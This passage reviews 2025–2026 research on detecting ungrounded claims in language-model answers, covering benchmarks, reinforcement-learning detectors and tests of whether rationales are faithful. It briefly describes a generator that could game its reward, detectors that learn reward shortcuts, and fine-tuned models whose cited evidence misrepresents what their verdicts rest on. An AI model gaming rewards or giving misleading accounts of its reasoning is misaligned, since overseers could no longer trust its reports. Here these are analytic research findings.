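In the first pass, the model checks each claim against overlapping chunks of the source, which by default have 25 sentences and share 10 with the next chunk. A fixed rule then merges the labels. The claim is labeled contradicted if any chunk contradicts it, supported if at least one chunk supports it and none contradicts it, and missing otherwise. In the second pass, the model checks the claim against the whole source and can overturn the first label. If the first pass found support or a contradiction, the prompt identifies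 the relevant chunk. If the first pass found neither, the model searches again without a hint.

Their example is a policy with four sentences. Only the free-trial plan is eligible for an extension. Only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity. The trial lasts 14 days. Eligible users may request one extension of seven days. With chunks of two sentences, the claims in a chatbot's answer get these labels:

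| Claim | Sentences 1–2 | Sentences 2–3 | Sentences 3–4 | After second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users | Contradicted | Contradicted | Missing | Contradicted |
| Verification is not required | Contradicted | Contradicted | Missing | Contradicted |
| The trial lasts 14 days | Missing | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Verified new users can get one 7-day extension | Missing | Missing | Missing | Supported |
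| The trial includes priority email support | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |

The claim about the extension depends on the first, second and fourth sentences, and no chunk contains all three, so the first pass alone would have flagged the claim. At the end, the software applies the strict rule to the final labels, so the verdict always follows from them.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on two relabelled versions of RAGTruth. On 408 answers, its F1 for whole answers was 77.6 percent, against 42.4 percent for Vectara's detector, the best of four baselines. On 2,675 answers, the figures were 84.5 and 72.4 percent. GPT-4o mini reached 72.7 percent on the smaller set when given the full source and answer in a single prompt, so most of the gap there has little to do with checking claims one by one. Checking claims individually helped far more with finding the exact words, raising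 F1 from 8.1 percent with the single prompt to 40.4 percent. The second pass added 3.6 points for whole answers on the smaller set and nothing on the larger one.

The method needs many calls to the model. Checking an answer with five claims against a 55-sentence source would take 15 calls in the first pass and five in the second, plus the calls that extract the claims. With a model as cheap as GPT-4o mini, the average cost was still about one cent per answer.

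After relabelling, the number of marked spans in the 408 answers rose from 86 to 865, so the original annotators had apparently missed most of the errors. This is a problem for other research that uses the original labels, because a detector loses points for correctly flagging an unmarked error, and a detector trained on those labels learns not to flag such errors. The new labels for the larger set may favour detectors built on language models, because Yu and colleagues used a language model to choose which cases to review.

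### Naming and correcting each error

In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 billion parameters to write a more detailed report. For each sentence of the answer, the model gives the evidence from the source, the type of any error, a justification and a corrected sentence. The six types of error include wrong entities, pronouns that refer to the wrong person, reversed causes and effects, and information from outside the source.

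Human annotators rarely provide all of this, so the researchers created errors deliberately. A language model writes a grounded summary of a document and identifies the source sentences behind each statement. It then inserts an error of a chosen type and explains the change. For instance, "The company forecast growth" becomes "The company grew". The type of error is known in advance, and the original sentence serves as the correction. This process produced 15,660 training examples.

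On their own test of 519 examples, the better model had a balanced accuracy of 92.3 percent, averaged over the six error types and "no error". The best general model, GPT-4o, had 64.7 percent. However, the test errors were made by the same procedure as the training errors, which gave the trained model a considerable advantage. On FRANK, a set of summaries with human labels for the same types of error, its lead nearly disappeared: it had 77.2 percent and DeepSeek-V3.2 had 77.1. On six datasets that ask only whether a claim is grounded, its average F1 was 83.7 percent, compared with 72.5 percent for Qwen3-8B, the model it was built from, and 85.9 percent for GPT-5.

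The researchers also removed parts of the report to see which ones mattered. The version built on Meta's Llama had a balanced accuracy of 90.9 percent with the full report, 75.0 percent without justifications and corrections, 69.9 percent without evidence, and 61.2 percent when it no longer went sentence by sentence. The effect of the justifications is slightly puzzling because the paper lists them after the error type. If the model writes in that order, the justifications come too late to affect which error type it chooses, and the benefit presumably comes mainly from training, where explaining an error may help the model learn to recognize it.

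### Rewarding overlap

Su and colleagues trained their detector, RL4HS, with reinforcement learning on RAGTruth. The model writes its reasoning and then lists the ungrounded spans. If the list and the human labels are both empty, the reward is 1. Otherwise, it is the F1 of their overlap, measured in characters. A model that marks half of the labelled text and nothing else has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its reward is 0.67.

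The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same answer. Each attempt gets an "advantage", which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

This makes an empty list too attractive. To be right about a grounded answer, the model only has to list nothing. To be right about an ungrounded one, it has to find the exact words. In this invented example, the model makes four attempts at each of two answers:

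| Attempt | Grounded answer: reward | Advantage | Ungrounded answer: reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty list | 1 | +1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Empty list | 1 | +1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Marks a span | 0 | −1.00 | 0.5 (partly right) | +1.73 |
| Marks a span | 0 | −1.00 | 0 (wrong place) | −0.58 |

Although half the answers are ungrounded, returning an empty list has an average advantage of +0.21 and marking a span has one of −0.21, so the model learns to mark less. Su and colleagues observed this during training, when recall fell while precision stayed fairly high.

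To correct this imbalance, Su and colleagues divide by the standard deviation as before, then halve the resulting advantages for every answer without ungrounded spans. They call this class-aware policy optimization (CAPO). In the example, the average advantage becomes −0.04 for an empty list and +0.04 for a marked span, which is close to balanced. Lowering the reward for a correct empty list from 1 to 0.5 would have no effect, because the standard deviation would also halve and the advantages would remain +1 and −1.

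CAPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average F1 for spans to 55.9 percent, from 54.2 percent with ordinary GRPO. Recall rose from 47.3 to 51.2 percent, while precision fell from 64.9 to 62.9 percent. A model of the same size, fine-tuned on the same data with supervision but without reasoning, had an average F1 of 50.1 percent, and OpenAI's o3, prompted to reason, had 51.2 percent.

Su and colleagues conclude that learned reasoning is highly beneficial, but their comparison doesn't quite establish this. The supervised model they compare with RL4HS neither reasons nor uses reinforcement learning, so either difference could explain the gain. They also left out LettuceDetect, which does not reason. According to Dong and colleagues, the larger version of LettuceDetect has an overall F1 of 58.9 percent, slightly above the 58.3 percent of a 14-billion-parameter RL4HS model.

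The reward also does not depend on the quality of the written steps. In one case, an article mentions that a restaurant offers catering, but the restaurant's business record does not list it. Before training, the model wrote that the record included catering and flagged nothing. After training, it flagged the right words, but in its steps it attributed the problem to a possible typographical error or misinterpretation and never stated plainly that the record does not list catering.

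### A generator that trains the detector

RL4HS learns from a fixed set of errors, which become less useful as the detector learns to catch them. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, train a second model, the generator, to produce harder ones. The generator and the detector start from the same small model. The generator reads a question and a document and writes an ungrounded answer, which the detector tries to catch ten times. If the detector succeeds three times, the generator's reward is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If it never succeeds, the reward is zero, so the generator is rewarded for errors that are hard but possible to catch.

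Next, the researchers freeze the generator and train the detector on the generator's output, mixed with grounded answers. They reward the detector only for a correct verdict, because a small generator can't reliably mark which of its own words are ungrounded. The two phases then repeat.

The generator could earn a reward by writing a grounded answer, which the detector would rarely flag. To prevent this, the software rewards an output only if it omits the known correct answer or names something that appears in neither the question nor the document. It also penalizes refusals and trivial replies. These tests are crude, because an answer can omit the expected fact and still be grounded, but they seem to work well enough. The researchers inspected ten outputs from each version of the generator and found that nine were ungrounded with the full set of tests, and none without the reward conditions.

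The questions came from HotpotQA, a Wikipedia-based collection, and the main test was RAGTruth. A reasoning detector built on Qwen2.5-7B averaged 70.1 percent F1 on whole answers after ordinary reinforcement learning on RAGTruth's labels. With self-play, it reached 72.9 percent after one round and 74.3 percent after three, about the same as GPT-4o with written reasoning (74.5 percent). A non-reasoning version scored higher, rising from 78.9 to 80.5 percent in one round. However, it started from human-labelled spans, while the reasoning version started from a small set of reasoning examples that the base model wrote, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

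A further experiment shows that the generator has to keep improving. Yang and colleagues trained another detector, based on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, and tested it on 11 datasets. With a fixed generator, the detector's average F1 fell from 83.3 percent after the first round to 73.6 percent after the second. With an evolving generator, F1 rose from 83.8 to 84.4 percent.

### Adding hints to the score

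Dong and colleagues argue that a single number is too coarse a reward for finding spans, because it combines whether the model found the error, whether it marked all of it, and whether it drew the boundaries correctly. Suppose the ungrounded words are "highest 75%", which is 11 characters, and the model marks the whole 100-character sentence containing them. Its recall is perfect but its precision is 0.11, so the reward is only 0.2. A model that marks only 10 characters of a 90-character error makes the opposite mistake and also gets 0.2, so the model can't tell from the reward what to change. If every attempt at a difficult answer scores zero, the model learns nothing from it.

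SOPO addresses this with a larger teacher model that reads the student's written steps during training. If an attempt scores below 0.6, the teacher may comment on the faulty steps and ask a guiding question, and the student tries again. The teacher is instructed not to reveal the answer. The reward is still based on F1, averaged over the attempts, with a deduction for extra attempts. After training, the student works alone and makes one attempt.

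The student was a Qwen3 reasoning model with 4 billion parameters. It first learned from 5,090 RAGTruth examples with reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, then trained on another 10,000 with the teacher's help. Its span F1 was 63.3 percent, compared with 60.2 percent for GRPO and 60.4 percent for CAPO from the same starting point. The hints worked better when they withheld the answer, as F1 was 61.7 percent when the teacher could reveal it. When the teacher gave comments but no guiding question, F1 was 59.5 percent.

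SOPO kept its lead over GRPO and CAPO when the researchers ran each finished model ten times on the test set. They did not repeat the training, so part of the difference could be due to chance in a single training run. The benefit of CAPO is also somewhat doubtful, because it again raised recall and lowered precision but left F1 almost unchanged. For whole answers, SOPO's F1 was 84.8 percent, compared with 84.7 percent for a supervised baseline. The teacher's hints helped the model mark errors more exactly but hardly changed how well it told grounded answers from ungrounded ones.

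## Does reasoning first make the verdict more accurate?

Reasoning first usually makes the verdict more accurate, but the gain ranges from nothing to about 20 points, depending on the claims, the model and especially the model's training. Most of the detectors described so far differ in several ways at once, so comparing them is weak evidence of what reasoning does. Better evidence comes from running one model on the same claims with and without written reasoning. Many of these tests use the LLM-AggreFact benchmark.

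### The benchmark and its leaders

The MiniCheck researchers assembled LLM-AggreFact from 11 datasets in which people judged whether a document supports a claim. A model's overall score is the unweighted mean of its balanced accuracies on the 11 datasets. The table shows the test set as Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe it in *GauntletScore*, and the results of nimble-v4-max, which had the highest published average on the leaderboard in mid-November 2026.

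| Dataset | Origin of the claims | Claims | Ungrounded | nimble-v4-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries of several sentences | 558 | 10% | 67.6 |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 558 | 49% | 78.6 |
| TofuEval-MediaS | Summaries of interviews | 726 | 24% | 73.3 |
| TofuEval-MeetB | Summaries of meetings | 772 | 19% | 82.4 |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences and their cited sources | 358 | 69% | 87.1 |
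| REVEAL | Steps in models' reasoning | 1,710 | 77% | 89.0 |
| ClaimVerify | Answers from AI search engines | 1,088 | 27% | 75.9 |
| FactCheck-GPT | Single facts from models' answers | 1,566 | 76% | 80.2 |
| ExpertQA | Answers to specialists' questions | 3,702 | 20% | 60.4 |
| LFQA | Long answers to questions | 1,911 | 41% | 89.0 |
| RAGTruth | Answers written from supplied material | 16,371 | 8% | 90.5 |

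RAGTruth contains more than half of the claims but has only one eleventh of the weight in the final average. AggreFact-CNN has 57 ungrounded claims, so catching one more of them raises the average 22 times as much as catching one more in RAGTruth.

Non-reasoning judges lead the table. The top five published systems, which average between 78.5 and 79.5 percent, are all "decision models" that answer a closed question with a probability and generate no text. Progress has been slow, since MiniCheck-7B, a larger version of MiniCheck from 2024, already averaged 77.4 percent.

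Hobbs and Hinson are founders of the company that sells GauntletScore, a checking engine that averaged 79.5 percent, level with nimble-v4-max. The engine uses two decision models to answer closed questions about each part of a claim. It also runs a slower general-purpose model unless both decision models rate the claim as supported with high confidence, which they did for only 20 percent of claims. The engine accepts a contradiction only if two of the three models agree on it.

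On their own, the two decision models scored 77.9 and 77.3 percent, so the engine added 1.7 and 2.2 points. About half of the smaller gain comes from AggreFact-CNN, where the engine caught 33 of the 57 ungrounded claims and the better decision model caught 21. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the engine scored 80.0 percent and the general-purpose model alone scored 79.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

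The engine is also stricter than the better decision model, with a sensitivity of 77 percent and a specificity of 82 percent, compared with 67 and 89 percent. If 5 percent of claims were ungrounded, about 18 percent of the engine's flags would be correct, compared with 24 percent of the decision model's. The engine keeps the individual answers behind each verdict, so a reviewer can inspect them. But Hobbs and Hinson don't disclose which models they use or how they prompt them, so their results can't show whether written reasoning helped.

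### A small model with and without steps

Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) report the largest benefit from reasoning first, in *ThinknCheck*. They had GPT-4o mini write short step-by-step reasoning for about 30,400 claims from the development part of LLM-AggreFact, and kept the 24,100 cases in which its verdict matched the human label. They trained one version of Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with one billion parameters, to write the reasoning before answering yes or no. They trained a second version on the same claims, with the same settings, to give only the answer.

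The researchers also tested both versions on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and on GSMClaims, which they made by turning school arithmetic problems into true and false claims. The figures are percentages, with balanced accuracy for the first two sets and plain accuracy for GSMClaims:

| Detector | LLM-AggreFact | SciFact | GSMClaims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, answer only | 55.7 | – | – |
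| Gemma 3 1B, prompted to reason | 51.4 | – | – |
| Trained to give only the answer | 57.5 | 21.7 | 49.4 |
| Trained to reason first | 78.1 | 64.7 | 52.2 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 77.4 | 50.0 | 51.3 |

Asking the original model to reason made it worse, while training it to reason made it slightly better than MiniCheck-7B, a model seven times its size. The training therefore seems to matter more than simply writing out the steps. Rao and colleagues attribute the whole 20.6-point gap between their two trained versions to reasoning, but there are reasons to think this overstates its effect.

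The 21.7 percent on SciFact is very strange, because guessing would give 50 percent. If every output contained a readable verdict, reversing the verdicts would give 78.3 percent, which is better than the reasoning version. It seems more likely that many outputs contained no readable verdict and were counted as mistakes. If the readable verdicts were right half the time, about 57 percent of the outputs would have to be unreadable. The paper doesn't report how many outputs were unreadable, so this explanation is a guess.

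Unreadable output could also have inflated the gap on LLM-AggreFact. If 26 percent of the answer-only version's outputs were unreadable, its readable verdicts would be about 78 percent accurate and reasoning would have added nothing. But the problem doesn't seem to have been equally common on every dataset. On GSMClaims, the answer-only version scored 49.4 percent, about the same as guessing. If 26 percent of its outputs were unreadable there too, the rest would have to be 67 percent accurate, far better than the reasoning version's 52.2 percent. Formatting failures may well explain the SciFact result, but their rate would have to vary a lot between datasets to explain the other results.

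A more likely explanation for the 57.5 percent is that the answer-only version hardly learned the task. Training on thousands of examples from the benchmark's own development set improved it by only 1.8 points. A small model can evidently learn to check claims without written steps, since the best of the original MiniCheck models is slightly smaller, at 0.8 billion parameters, and writes no reasoning, yet averaged 74.7 percent on ten of the same datasets. Perhaps the shared training settings worked better when each example had a paragraph to learn from instead of a single word.

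The researchers generated the outputs at a temperature of 1.0, which may have reduced accuracy. At this setting, the software picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 70 percent will answer "no" 30 percent of the time, even though always choosing the more likely answer would be more accurate. This probably harms immediate verdicts more than verdicts that follow several sentences of argument, because the argument usually leaves less doubt about the answer.

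The lead over MiniCheck-7B on SciFact is doubtful too. MiniCheck scored 50.0 percent, which is what a detector gets by giving every claim the same verdict. But *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports 89.8 percent for the same model on 89 SciFact claims. That study used macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for grounded and ungrounded claims, and had removed vague claims, but neither difference seems large enough to explain a gap of 40 points.

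Rao and colleagues also sorted the reasoning version's outputs into ten groups by rationale length. Balanced accuracy was highest for rationales of medium length. The model tended to accept claims that merely shared words with the document when its rationale was very short, and to flag grounded claims when its rationale was very long. The model probably writes more about difficult claims, so this result doesn't show that cutting long rationales would help.

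Further training with reinforcement learning lowered the model's balanced accuracy from 78.1 to 74.2 percent. The reward covered only the output format and the verdict, and the model increasingly accepted any claim that reused the document's phrases. The run lasted only 400 steps, so a longer one or a better reward might have improved accuracy.

### Switching reasoning off

Models with a switchable reasoning mode, such as HalluGuard and Qwen3, allow a closer comparison, but a model may still have been trained much more in one mode than in the other.

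Bergeron and colleagues trained HalluGuard on synthetic claims about ordinary web pages. They filtered 250,000 pages down to 86,024 and used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to rewrite each page in one of 18 styles, such as a formal report or an interview. The Llama model then wrote one claim per page. Half of the claims were grounded, a quarter contradicted the page, and a quarter added something to it.

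Next, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B each wrote reasoning, a verdict and a justification for every claim. The researchers treated the larger model's response as the good example and the smaller model's as the bad one. They dropped a pair if the larger model's verdict didn't match the intended label, or if either of two other models didn't rank its response above the smaller model's. This left 75,360 pairs. HalluGuard is Qwen3-4B trained on these pairs to make the good responses more likely than the bad ones.

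The finished HalluGuard model averaged 75.7 percent on LLM-AggreFact when it reasoned, compared with 73.8 percent for Qwen3-4B with reasoning. With reasoning turned off, HalluGuard's average fell to 67.6 percent. On RAGTruth alone, its score fell 21.8 points, from 84.0 percent to about 62.

This comparison isn't quite fair to the faster mode either. The researchers trained HalluGuard only on responses that contained reasoning, so they tested the faster mode without training it. They also counted any response that broke the required format as wrong. That rule can lower scores sharply, as Qwen3-0.6B averaged 35.0 percent under it and scored only 14.9 percent on RAGTruth, far below guessing.

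Formatting was not a problem when HalluGuard reasoned, since apparently only about 0.4 percent of its responses on RAGTruth were malformed. The published table of its verdicts covers 16,311 claims, 60 fewer than the dataset contains. Counting those 60 as mistakes gives exactly the reported 84.0 percent, while leaving them out gives 84.2. Bergeron and colleagues give no such counts for the mode without reasoning, so some of the 21.8-point difference may be due to formatting.

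Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *From Detection to Diagnosis*, using three models in both modes. Two were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B without further training. They built the third, HDM-4B-RL, from Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on 18,453 synthetic examples. The reward depended on the output format, the verdict and how well the model located the ungrounded sentences.

They used HaluBench, which consists of six sets of questions and answers, and added SummEval, a set of news summaries. The table shows macro F1 without and with reasoning on four of the seven sets, and the average over all seven:

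| Test set | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | HDM-4B-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general questions) | 73.6 → 75.2 | 80.9 → 77.6 | 82.8 → 84.0 |
| RAGTruth | 58.3 → 61.3 | 57.8 → 69.4 | 63.7 → 68.5 |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic) | 52.3 → 76.2 | 70.6 → 80.1 | 50.9 → 74.4 |
| SummEval (news summaries) | 66.4 → 76.3 | 72.6 → 78.2 | 70.8 → 75.9 |
| Average of all seven sets | 64.9 → 76.7 | 74.1 → 81.7 | 70.1 → 79.7 |

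Reasoning raised every model's average by 7.6 to 11.8 points. The two Qwen3 models had no extra training for this task, so training in only one mode can't explain their gains. This makes them better evidence that reasoning helps than the results of ThinknCheck or HalluGuard.

The gains are uneven, though. DROP and a set of calculation-heavy financial questions account for 61 percent of Qwen3-4B's total gain. On the other five sets, the average gain was 6.5 points for Qwen3-4B, 5.3 for Qwen3-32B and 3.3 for HDM-4B-RL. Reasoning made Qwen3-32B worse on HaluEval and lowered HDM-4B-RL's score by almost three points on one of the medical sets.

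HalluGuard and HDM-4B-RL both started as Qwen3-4B, but turning reasoning off lowered HalluGuard's score on RAGTruth by 21.8 points and HDM-4B-RL's by only 4.8. The two studies used different measures and selections from the dataset, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, such a large difference suggests that much of HalluGuard's loss came from its training or output format.

### Reasoning without a source

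*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) compared five Qwen3 models, with 8 to 235 billion parameters, with and without reasoning. Reasoning made the models better at locating and correcting errors in altered encyclopedia passages and answers to factual questions.

However, this part of their benchmark provides no source, so the models must rely on knowledge from training. One example passage connects Samsung's television service with the webOS operating system. The reasoning model used that knowledge to identify webOS as LG's system and Tizen as Samsung's, and correctly flagged the passage. If a groundedness detector were given a source that also named webOS, the same knowledge would lead it to flag a grounded claim.

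Another part of the benchmark contains only descriptions of invented people, places and events. The models could answer "uncertain", which earned half a point. With reasoning, they answered "uncertain" less often and recognized more of the inventions. This is weak evidence of better judgment, because the set contains no genuine descriptions that a model could wrongly flag. Web search results generally helped the models more than reasoning did, which suggests that missing facts limited them more than a lack of careful thought. In groundedness detection the source already supplies the facts, so the gains would probably differ in size.

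### When the labels are wrong

All these comparisons depend on the human labels being right. Seo and colleagues checked the labels of 1,749 claims from the 11 LLM-AggreFact datasets and from SciFact, Hover and CoverBench. Hover has claims that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and CoverBench has complex claims about material such as tables. Before checking the labels, the researchers used a language model to remove claims too vague to verify, such as those with an unexplained "it" or "this". They also removed claims copied almost word for word from the document.

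Four language models then judged each claim and explained their verdicts. The researchers selected the claims where at least one model disagreed with the human label and separate automatic judges found that model's reasoning complete, coherent and sound. Two people examined each of these 344 claims and concluded that the label was wrong in 117, the claim was ambiguous in 159, and the model was wrong in 68. The mislabelled claims made up 6.7 percent of all 1,749 claims, and the ambiguous ones made up 9.1 percent.

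One of the ambiguous claims is that the betting company Paddy Power apologized for an offensive tweet. According to the document, a spokesperson said, "It was a joke, and no offense was meant." Readers would disagree about whether this is an apology. Other claims depended on outside knowledge, missing context or how far a number could be rounded. The examiners' answers matched in only 52.4 percent of cases in the first round.

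The researchers put the ambiguous claims in a set called GrayFacts. The other 1,590, with corrected labels, became ClearFacts. The table gives macro F1, with each detector's rank among the nine compared:

| Detector | Original labels | ClearFacts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
| MiniCheck-7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
| OpenAI o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning version | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |
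| Llama-3.3-70B, reasoning version | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68.9 (6th) | 81.2 (6th) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.9 (8th) | 78.1 (8th) |

MiniCheck, the only non-reasoning judge here, fell from second to fifth place when the labels were corrected. With the original labels it had beaten o1 and both open reasoning models, which could lead someone to conclude that reasoning brings no advantage. But the audit may have contributed to the fall. People reviewed a label only if at least one of four language models disagreed with it, so a wrong label stayed in place if MiniCheck disagreed with it but none of the four did. The researchers left those four models out of the ranking, but some closely related models remain in it.

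The same selection affects GrayFacts, which includes a claim only if a strong language model disagreed with its original label. This partly explains the low scores on those labels, 30.9 percent for MiniCheck and 9.4 percent for o1. Seo and colleagues find it surprising that strong models did so badly.

The two open models allow a more direct comparison. DeepSeek trained the reasoning version of each on text from its own reasoning model, R1. On ClearFacts, the reasoning version beat the plain one by 3.6 points for Llama and 1.7 points for Qwen. With the original labels, the leads were 2.8 and 1.9 points, so correcting the labels hardly changed the result.

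However, the plain models also received a prompt to think step by step, so the comparison measures how much training a model to reason adds to prompting it to reason. Adding nine worked examples to the prompt helped the plain Llama model more, raising its score from 78.1 to 84.8 percent.

The corrections also bear on GauntletScore. The audit reduced the number of ungrounded claims in the AggreFact-CNN sample from 47 to 21 and raised the number of grounded ones from 47 to 62. Apparently many of the supposed errors in these summaries weren't clear errors. About half of GauntletScore's lead over its better decision model came from catching 12 more such errors, so that part of the lead could shrink considerably with better labels.

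RAGTruth seems to have the opposite problem. A new annotation of 408 of its answers, described in the previous section, increased the number of marked spans tenfold. For their own, larger set, Yu and colleagues had a language model check 2,675 answers against the original labels. The model disagreed with the labels in 1,546 cases. After two of the researchers reviewed each of these, the team reported 1.68 times more hallucination cases than in the original annotation. They also inspected 70 cases in which the model had agreed with the label, and found more than 98 percent of them correct.

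With the original labels, LettuceDetect's larger model had a precision of 80 percent and a recall of 78 percent. On the 2,675 relabelled answers, Yu and colleagues measured a precision of 91 percent and a recall of 55 percent for LettuceDetect, so some of its supposed false alarms had presumably been real errors.

By the same logic, many of HalluGuard's 1,396 supposed false alarms on RAGTruth may be correct detections. If reasoning helps a judge find errors that the annotators missed, scoring against the original labels will understate its benefit.

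The two audits don't agree about RAGTruth, though. In Seo and colleagues' sample, the number of grounded claims stayed at 50, while ungrounded claims fell from 50 to 43. They worked with single sentences, and in a trial on 100 RAGTruth claims, their filter removed 85 as unverifiable. Yu and colleagues looked at whole answers without such a filter. Many of the additional errors may be in the vague sentences that Seo and colleagues discarded, but nobody seems to have checked this.

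### Type of claim, model size and training

Reasoning helps most with claims that require a calculation or several connected facts. On the LLM-AggreFact claims in ClearFacts, o1 and MiniCheck-7B score about the same, with macro F1 of 85.4 and 86.7 percent. On the Hover claims, o1 scores 84.6 percent to MiniCheck-7B's 76.8, and on CoverBench, 81.9 to 60.0. Because o1 is also a much larger model, reasoning can't explain all of the difference, but the pattern matches the large gains on DROP when reasoning is turned on in a single model.

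For ordinary summaries, a good non-reasoning judge may be just as accurate as one that reasons. In tests by Liu and colleagues, MiniCheck-7B scored 78.6 percent on SummEval, slightly ahead of Qwen3-32B with reasoning (78.2) and OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini (77.9). On DROP, however, MiniCheck-7B scored 64.8 percent, compared with 80.1 for Qwen3-32B with reasoning.

A model can write out its reasoning and still read carelessly. Of the 68 model errors that Seo and colleagues confirmed, 47 percent came from overlooking a detail of the claim and 37 percent from misinterpreting the evidence. Only 7 percent were numerical errors. All four models had written out their reasoning, and the automatic judges had found it sound.

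A very small model may be unable to do the arithmetic even when it writes out the steps. ThinknCheck, with one billion parameters, correctly judged 52.2 percent of the arithmetic claims in GSMClaims, barely better than guessing. Rao and colleagues raised this to 61.0 percent by adding about a thousand scientific and arithmetic examples to its training data.

Among larger models, reasoning can partly make up for having fewer parameters. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B averaged 76.7 percent with reasoning, while Qwen3-32B averaged 74.1 percent without it. Reasoning improved the larger model's average by 7.6 points and the smaller model's by 11.8, perhaps because the larger model could already work out more without writing down its reasoning. Two models are too few to establish a trend, especially when their developers had trained both to reason. Prompting a model to reason without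 that training is less reliable, as the results for Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5-7B showed.

The clearest evidence on training comes from ClearCheck, an 8-billion-parameter detector that Seo and colleagues built from a Llama model. For each training claim, a much larger Llama model wrote two responses, one with only the verdict and one with reasoning before the verdict. ClearCheck learned from both with equal weight. On ClearFacts, it scored 83.8 percent both with and without reasoning. Another version, built from a slightly smaller model, scored slightly higher without reasoning (82.8 percent) than with it (81.9 percent).

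Reasoning made little difference to ClearCheck's accuracy, even on the difficult sets. It scored 84.3 percent on Hover and 67.9 percent on CoverBench with reasoning, and 83.9 and 69.0 percent without it. Training may explain why the Qwen3 models gained much more from reasoning on DROP. They had not been trained to give direct verdicts on this task, whereas ClearCheck was trained both with and without reasoning, including on 25,200 synthetic claims that required facts from several documents.

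Reasoning did help ClearCheck during training. A version trained on the same claims but only with direct verdicts scored 80.9 percent, 2.9 points below the full version when that also answered without reasoning. Liu and colleagues trained HDM-4B-RL only in reasoning mode, but it improved on Qwen3-4B's average by more without reasoning (5.2 points) than with it (2.9 points). A model can apparently learn from written reasoning and then do without it, at least for the kinds of claims it was trained on. An operator who trains a detector this way may get much of the benefit of reasoning without having the detector write any out when it checks an answer.

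## Are the written explanations worth their cost?

Written steps can make a verdict more accurate even if nobody reads them. An explanation meant for readers can locate the fault, suggest a correction and help a person check the verdict. If a detector flags the shop's reply about the blue kettle without comment, the shop can only withhold the reply or ask the chatbot to try again. But if the rationale shows that the order comes to $45.50 and free shipping requires more than $50, a person or a program can correct the sentence about shipping and keep the rest.

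According to *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), professional fact-checkers want explanations that they can replicate and verify, and that show which evidence led to the verdict and what is uncertain or missing. A rationale can appear to do all this and still misrepresent how the detector reached its verdict. Researchers call a rationale "faithful" if it reflects what determined the verdict.

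### Removing the cited evidence

One test of faithfulness is to delete the passage that a detector cites and run the detector again. If a verdict of "grounded" depended on that passage, it should change to "ungrounded".

*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) repeats this test over several rounds. The models read a claim and a set of numbered sentences, label the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and list the sentences they relied on. The software deletes those sentences and asks again, four times in all. Every claim has enough evidence at the start, so a model that relies on the evidence should switch to "not enough information" after the first deletion. In one example, a model correctly accepts the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, citing sentence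 1. After the software deletes that sentence, the model still accepts the claim but cites sentence 7.

The main measure, immediate sensitivity, is the share of the original accuracy that disappears after the first deletion:

immediate sensitivity = 1 − (accuracy after one deletion / accuracy before)

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B labelled 83.1 percent of claims correctly with the full evidence. After one deletion, it still gave the original label for 46.7 percent, so its immediate sensitivity was 1 − 46.7/83.1, or 43.8 percent. A model that relied entirely on its cited sentences would score 100. These are the results on FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia articles, in percent:

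| Model | Accuracy with full evidence | Accuracy lost after one deletion | Accuracy lost after four deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87.2 | 54.9 | 78.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8 | 75.2 | 98.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.2 | 67.0 | 95.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1 | 43.8 | 67.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, standard fine-tuning | 96.2 | 10.8 | 11.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with deletions | 95.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 |

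The model with standard fine-tuning is the most accurate, and it finds most of the evidence that human annotators marked. But its verdicts hardly change when that evidence is removed, so someone who read its citations would get a false idea of what the verdicts depended on.

Deng and colleagues conclude that models fall back on what they learned in training. That is probably only part of the explanation. A document may support a claim in several places, in which case keeping the verdict is correct. A model may also cite the wrong sentence, so that the real evidence stays in the document, although the citation would then be misleading. For the fine-tuned model, the training data may matter most. The researchers excluded claims that lacked enough evidence, so this model was apparently never trained on an example where "not enough information" was the right answer.

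The last row of the table shows the researchers' remedy. They train the model on each claim twice, once with the full text and once without the supporting sentences, and teach it to answer "not enough information" when those sentences are missing. The test uses almost the same procedure, so a high score on FEVER isn't surprising. But immediate sensitivity also stayed above 92 percent on three other sets of claims, about science, climate and COVID-19. On the climate claims, the remedy lowered accuracy with full evidence from 84.5 percent with standard fine-tuning to 74.9 percent. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from answers the standard model remembered, which a groundedness detector shouldn't use.

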